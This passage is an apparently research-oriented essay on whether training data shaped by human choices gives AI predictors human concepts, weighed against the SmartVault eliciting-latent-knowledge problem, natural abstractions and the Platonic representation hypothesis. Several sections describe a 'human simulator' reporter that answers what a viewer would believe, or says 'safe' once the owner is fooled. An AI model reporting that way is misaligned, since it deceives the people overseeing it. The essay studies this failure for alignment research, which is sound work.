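Models trained on satellite pictures can analyze some medical images better than models trained on photographs. In *Beyond Natural-Image Foundation Models*, Budimir, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared frozen DINOv3 models of equal size, one trained on satellite pictures and the other on photographs, using images of the retina. On a measure of overlap with experts' outlines, the satellite model scored 42.5 for areas of bleeding in wide-angle pictures, and the photograph model scored 37.3. The satellite model was also better at tracing blood vessels in another type of scan, but the two were practically equal on vessels in ordinary photographs of the retina. The researchers had expected the satellite model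 to have an advantage because rivers and roads form branching networks similar to blood vessels.

These experiments suggest that the subject of the pictures affects which distinctions a model represents well, but they don't show that people's concepts explain the effect. Rivers and blood vessels branch whether or not anyone finds them interesting, so a model can learn a useful pattern from one and apply it to the other even if people have no word that covers both.

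### How free a dataset can be

Whether a dataset free of human concepts could exist depends on what it has to be free of.

| Free of | Is it possible? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One particular concept, such as "dog" | Yes, easily | Dead leaves pictures |
| All kinds of everyday object | Yes, for some subjects | Zero-bias collisions |
| All concepts that people's choices put there | Perhaps nearly | Cameras spread by area |
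| All concepts that people have | Only if there is almost nothing to learn | Independent random pixels |
| All traces of a human decision | No | None |

Footage from cameras spread by area would not be quite free of human concepts, because the cameras' colour filters would still reflect human eyesight and somebody would still choose their height. Engineers could use sensors that record more of the spectrum, but they would still have to decide where the range ends.

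Requiring data to be free of every concept people have is much stricter, because concepts like "solid thing", "edge" and "hotter" would help predict almost any recording of the physical world, even one that no person influenced.

Most real datasets fall between the extremes, and where a dataset falls can differ from one concept to another. GraphDOP's observations contain almost nothing about dogs or diamonds, a good deal about hurricanes, and a direct record of what people call wind. Human concepts of thousands of everyday categories influence what a collection of Instagram photographs contains, but the concept of a muon has little effect on it.

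## Whether human-shaped data undercuts the thought experiments

Some human influence remains even when chance decides where a camera goes, and most real footage contains much more of it. The reply to the SmartVault argument builds on this influence in four steps:

1. People choose the data on which any realistic predictor trains.
2. Their choices carry human concepts.
3. A predictor trained on such data represents those concepts in a form that people can easily read.
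4. The feared ontology mismatch is therefore unrealistic.

### How far the premises hold

People choose almost all training data, though sometimes they don't choose most of what it records. ECMWF's weather network, for example, learns largely from satellites that measure whatever they pass over. A robot that moved its own camera would also control some of the framing, and its footage would depend more on its task than on what a photographer found interesting.

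Human choices in collecting data convey some human concepts but not others. A photographer who fills the frame with a dog makes a model more likely to learn the concept "dog", and a biologist who dyes cell nuclei puts them in their own colour channel. Camera filters carry the limits of human eyesight into the data, but almost no categories of object. Nobody frames a shot around most of what a vault's predictor would need to represent, such as the wiring behind the walls.

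The evidence that predictors represent these concepts in a readable form is mixed. A network trained without labels on one child's head-camera video represented different dogs similarly. But the network that learned a double pendulum from video stored the pendulum's variables in a disorganized form, and researchers could not recover Newton's force law from a transformer that forecast planetary orbits well.

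The kind of concept also matters. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes perceptual concepts, such as "dog", "round" and "this diamond", from theoretical ones. Once a system can reliably recognise dogs, a more advanced system may have no better way to do it than by the features people use. But physicists keep replacing their theoretical concepts with more useful ones, and an advanced system would probably continue to do so. It might also invent specialised concepts for its own tasks, just as the concept of a pawn came with the invention of chess.

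In the SmartVault, "diamond" is a perceptual concept, but the method of theft may involve theoretical ones. Christiano and colleagues imagined an attack that corrupts a computer's memory through a fact about transistors that no human knows. A predictor could have our concept of a diamond and still represent the theft using concepts we lack.

This is also why the conclusion wouldn't follow even if all the premises were true. If they were, a predictor would have our concepts, but it could also have others that we lack, and those could cause a mismatch. A zoologist has every animal concept that a five-year-old has, but the child still can't follow the zoologist's reasoning.

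### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues worked by playing a game between a builder, who proposes ways to train an honest reporter, and a breaker, who looks for ways they could fail. Each round has five moves:

1. The builder proposes a training method.
2. The breaker describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside.
3. The builder explains what a good reporter would do in that world.
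4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's world is implausible or inconsistent, or that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder can't defend a method, the game starts again with a new one. Training on scenes that people understand failed because it could produce the human simulator, a reporter that predicts what a viewer would believe. The builder next proposed having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the recordings herself, since she would know which trick she had used. The breaker's counterexample was a reporter that reasons as well as it can within the human ontology and checks for every trick a person could think of. It would still miss a trick that relied on facts unknown to people.

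The builder then gave people AI assistants to help them learn more science, and finally let them adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. The breaker pointed out that the best model might have no node for a diamond or a robber. People who used it could forecast the video but might be unable to say anything about the diamond. Ontology mismatch then became the central problem.

The breaker's world only has to be possible, not likely. Christiano and colleagues feared that a method suited to human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, before there was time to develop another. They also thought researchers could make faster progress on simple invented cases than on real systems.

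Under these rules, the argument from human-shaped data helps the builder little. It suggests that a foreign ontology is less likely, but the builder has to show that training would produce the good reporter anyway. To do that, the builder would need to argue that some specified kind of data forces a predictor to use readable human concepts, and none of the experiments on framing or curation comes close to showing this. The argument is more useful to someone who rejects the worst-case standard, such as an engineer deciding which risks to work on first.

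Human-shaped data may even help the breaker. A wrong answer counts as a clear failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model has the knowledge to answer correctly. A predictor that has absorbed human concepts is more likely to understand the question. It might also make the human simulator easier to learn, since it would already contain information about what people notice.

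### Mismatches in models trained on human text

Christiano and colleagues did not think a deep mismatch about physics was very likely. They also described an AI that uses higher-level concepts than ours and forecasts events from sociological principles, without referring to any individual's beliefs.

They were "by far most worried" about messy mismatches, which can't be cleanly described as higher- or lower-level versions of human concepts. Their example was large language models. They thought these might use mostly human concepts, but might also do some of their thinking in alien ways that have no short explanation, and might become harder to understand as the models surpassed people.

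Language models learn from text that people wrote, which is about as human-shaped as data can be, so the mismatch that most worried Christiano and colleagues doesn't depend on raw observations. The argument from human-shaped data is strongest against a predictor that represents the world only as atoms, a case they already thought improbable.

Their illustration dates from 2021, and researchers have since learned to recognise far more inside these models. In 2024, for example, Anthropic found millions of features in one of its language models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to text about the bridge and to pictures of it. The researchers said they had found only part of what the model had learned. Human text evidently gives models many human concepts, but this doesn't tell us what else they contain.

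Human-shaped data can teach a predictor foreign concepts as well as familiar ones. Resizing, interpolation and compression are human choices, but they leave traces that people have no everyday concept for, such as the faint marks of resizing in a picture. A predictor has reason to learn these traces, and doing so moves it further from the ordinary human ontology.

Even completely solving mismatch might not make the vault safe. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether mismatch made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty, because a predictor might also learn to pursue goals or run learning processes of its own.

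### The diamond behind a faked picture

A camera aimed at a diamond records many pictures of it, so training a predictor on those pictures encourages it to learn what the diamond looks like. But the owner needs to know whether the diamond is there when the picture is fake.

The measure of gain from the three-part test (how much an extra input lowers the loss) can be applied to this question. Suppose a thief puts a perfect screen in front of the camera, and the extra input states whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The frames are the same either way, so the gain is zero. Now suppose that the screen tears in one recording out of a hundred, and that the pedestal behind it is as likely to be empty as not. The input saves the predictor one bit when the screen tears and nothing otherwise:

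gain = 0.01 × log₂ 2 = 0.01 bits per recording

A single compressed photograph can take 800,000 bits, so training on footage rewards a predictor very little for tracking a hidden diamond, however many visible diamonds people have filmed. In the experiment with a ball inside a closed box, V-JEPA 2's predictor usually lost track of the ball within half a second.

The predictor must represent the screen, or it would forecast the wrong frames. So the question "Does the video show what is happening in the room?" is about something the predictor has to represent, but "Where is the diamond?" may not be. If the predictor has stopped tracking the diamond, it has no hidden information about the diamond's location for a reporter to extract.

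A predictor with an entirely human concept of a diamond could still have a bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues described a robber who first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering has succeeded, the owner will certainly believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain that the robber will take it. If training rewards quick answers, a reporter may learn to answer "safe" as soon as it can tell either that the diamond will be safe or that the owner will think so.

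### Different sensors and different goals

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives another reason to expect a predictor to share our concepts, because it traces them to the world rather than to whoever chose the data. Alfred Harwood argued in *Abstractions are not Natural* that when learners converge on the same concepts, it is almost entirely because the learners are similar.

Harwood imagined two systems observing the same scene through cameras that were identical except that one recorded in colour and the other in black and white. If only the system with the colour camera formed the concept "blue", people would attribute the difference to the cameras and keep the hypothesis. He thought the hypothesis needed so many exceptions of this kind that it would end up covering only learners with similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals.

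He illustrated the last two with a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels. An agent can turn pixels black or white, and scores points for black ones in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, it could store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, but a short program would need the concept "top half". An agent that saw the same grid but was rewarded for a white rim and a black centre would learn "rim" and "centre" instead.

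Wentworth replied that learners need to share most of their environment but don't need similar sensors. The more their sensors differ, the more capable he expects them to have to be before they converge. People can't see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, yet all three became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He also said that if different goals or constraints kept learners with general-purpose abilities from converging, that would count against his hypothesis. A system could do without natural abstractions, for instance by simulating everything at the quantum level, but this would take enormous resources.

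Wentworth's example involves people who can build instruments and run experiments. A predictor that only receives black-and-white video can't hold up a prism. It might still infer that two lamps of the same grey differ in some way, because drivers stop when one is lit and go when the other is.

A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* pointed out that if both of Harwood's agents were on the same board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict what the other will do. Likewise, people in a video act on human concepts whether or not a person aimed the camera. If thieves go after diamonds and ignore glass, distinguishing the two helps predict what the thieves will do, and that benefit doesn't come from framing or curation.

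Harwood's scepticism helps the argument from human-shaped data. If convergence depends on learners being similar, engineers already supply some of that similarity when they build cameras around human eyesight and train models on scenes that people film. But they don't give a predictor human goals or the limits of a human brain. On Harwood's view, a very capable predictor whose only goal is to forecast pixels could therefore move away from our concepts, while on Wentworth's view greater capability should bring it closer to them.

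*Natural Latents* (2025) makes part of the hypothesis precise by giving conditions that guarantee a translation between ontologies. Suppose two cameras film a room from opposite sides, and their recordings have nothing in common except whether the lamp is on. Either recording shows whether the lamp is on, and once someone knows that, neither recording gives any further information about the other. "The lamp is on" therefore meets the conditions. Some sets of observations have no such variable, and useful cases usually meet the conditions only approximately. If a thief fakes both cameras' pictures perfectly, neither recording shows whether the diamond is there, so "the diamond is there" fails the conditions for that pair of recordings.

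### Physics from a few frames

An older dispute concerns how much a learner can work out beyond what people meant to record. In his 2008 story "That Alien Message", Yudkowsky imagined a civilisation much cleverer than ours that learns a great deal from very few pictures of another universe. He also claimed that an ideally rational superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the leading one.

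The pseudonymous writer titotal replied in 2023, in "Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?", that so few frames do not contain enough information, because much simpler theories would explain them just as well. A short calculation supports this. Three frames give three positions, and so an acceleration in pixels per frame squared, but not the size of a pixel or the time between frames. Under Newton's law, gravity also gets slightly stronger as the apple approaches the Earth, which moves the apple an extra 0.05 micrometres over a one-metre fall. If a metre covers 1,000 pixels, that is about one twenty-thousandth of a pixel, so the frames can't even distinguish Newton's law from a constant downward pull.

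Yudkowsky claimed only that the learner would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, so this doesn't refute him outright. The learner could also think of general relativity because it is mathematically simple, even if the apple provided little evidence for it.

Neither position gives much support to the argument from human-shaped data. If Yudkowsky is right, a photographer's interest in the apple hardly limits what a capable learner will infer from the picture. If titotal is right, the frames leave many theories open, and the learner's own preference for some theories over others, which might not match a human's, determines which one it adopts. A realistic predictor would receive millions of hours of footage, which would narrow the choice, but most of it would show ordinary objects under conditions where rival theories of gravity make almost identical predictions.

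### Inherited concepts as evidence

If people put a human concept into the data, a model may inherit it from the data. Researchers who find the concept in the model may then mistake its presence for evidence that the concept is natural, meaning that the world would lead many learners to it.

Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. Let "found" mean that researchers find the concept in a trained model. Then

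odds after = odds before × P(found | natural) / P(found | not natural)

Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that a concept is natural. The probabilities in the first two rows below are invented for illustration, and the others follow from them.

| | Data without human influence | Human-shaped data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding the concept if it is natural | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of finding it if it is not natural | 20% | 70% |
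| Confidence after finding it | 82% | 58% |
| Confidence after failing to find it | 11% | 14% |

If human choices shaped the data, finding the concept in the model barely changes the person's mind, because the model would probably have had it anyway. Not finding it is still informative, provided that the model was capable enough and the researchers knew how to look for it.

Testing more models may not help if they share training data. If ten models trained on human-shaped data all had the concept and the results were independent, the odds would grow by a factor of (0.95/0.70)¹⁰, or about 21, and confidence would rise to 95%. But if the models share their data, so that either all of them have the concept or none does, ten results provide no more evidence than one, and confidence stays at 58%.

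It is hard to draw reassurance from both inheritance and natural abstractions. The more we attribute the human concepts in today's models to human choices in their training data, the less we can learn from those models about a predictor trained on something else. Inheritance offers some protection when the training data resemble what people usually record, while natural abstractions would offer protection across a much wider range of data.

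The two explanations can both be true. *Representing Beauty* (2025), a paper on aesthetics in machine learning, claims that human influence helps models reach universal representations sooner. If so, a model trained without human-shaped data would eventually reach the same concepts, but only an experiment that excludes such data could confirm this.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) contains the best-known evidence for convergence. In it, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained with different aims on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. On this view, pictures and text are two kinds of shadow, and better models recover more of the world that casts them.

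Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture-caption pair, they listed the ten pictures that the vision model represented as most similar to the picture and the ten captions that the language model represented as most similar to the caption, then counted how many pairs appeared on both lists. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to produce lists that agreed more with those of vision models. The scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two shared pairs in ten, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong or weak alignment.

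They also gave a mathematical reason for convergence. Certain contrastive learners end up with representations in which the similarity of two observations a and b, apart from a constant, is

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

This measure is zero if a and b occur together as often as expected by chance, and negative if less often. In an idealised world where pictures and text each preserve all the information about an event, models trained on either learn the same similarities.

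Those similarities describe the events in the training data, however, and curation can change them. Take the earlier example in which faces and fine scenery each appear in 20% of clips, independently of each other, and a curator keeps every clip with at least one of them. Before the selection, their similarity is log₂(0.04 / 0.04) = 0. Afterwards, each appears in 55.6% of the remaining clips and both appear in 11.1%, so the similarity is

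log₂(0.111 / (0.556 × 0.556)) ≈ −1.5

A vision model trained on the selected clips and a language model trained on full descriptions of them would converge on exactly the same negative correlation between faces and scenery, which the curator's selection rule created.

The same doubt applies to one of the hypothesis's most appealing results. Huh and colleagues found that colours have a similar arrangement in language models, in statistics from small photographs, and in a standard map of human colour perception. But engineers had designed the colour processing in the cameras that took the photographs around human eyesight, and people with that eyesight wrote the text the models learned from, so the three are not independent evidence about the physics of light. Huh and colleagues acknowledged the related bias that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, so models might become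 human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Later critics have mostly questioned the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. They estimated the chance level by shuffling the captions among the pictures, and corrected the scores for it. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and a common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly place the same things near each other, but not at the same distances, and they regard this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

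*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the contrast between the two kinds of measure is hard to interpret because they differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, adds that agreement about neighbours doesn't justify conclusions about a unified structure of reality.

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, noted that in a set of only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the set, and some are neighbours only because nothing closer is available. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger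 sets. The agreement between vision and language did hold up when they kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the set.

Koepke and colleagues took this as a sign that the models share broad categories, which they said they would expect from overlapping internet data. Their experiments don't test this inheritance explanation against the alternative that the world favours those categories. They also describe a 2025 finding by Tjandrasuwita and others that alignment depends on how much information two kinds of data share.

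The test data could also contribute. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the data given to a trained model as well as on the model itself. People choose Wikipedia's pictures to illustrate its text, so a comparison based on them favours the distinctions that people draw in both. A stronger test would take models trained on recordings that nobody framed and compare them on similar recordings. The study that trained models on photographs, satellite images and cells did part of this, but it used only photographs to compare them with human brains.

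Broad agreement would still be useful to the SmartVault's owner, because it could help a translator find "diamond" in the predictor's ontology. It would help less in telling the diamond from a good copy. In one example from Koepke and colleagues, a vision model matches a picture of a car with a picture of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car in any pose. Both models have the category "car", but they sort its members differently. They still partly agree within categories. On ImageNet pictures with detailed captions, vision and language models reached 77% to 85% of the agreement found between two vision models. But the diamond and its copy may differ only in details that this agreement doesn't cover.
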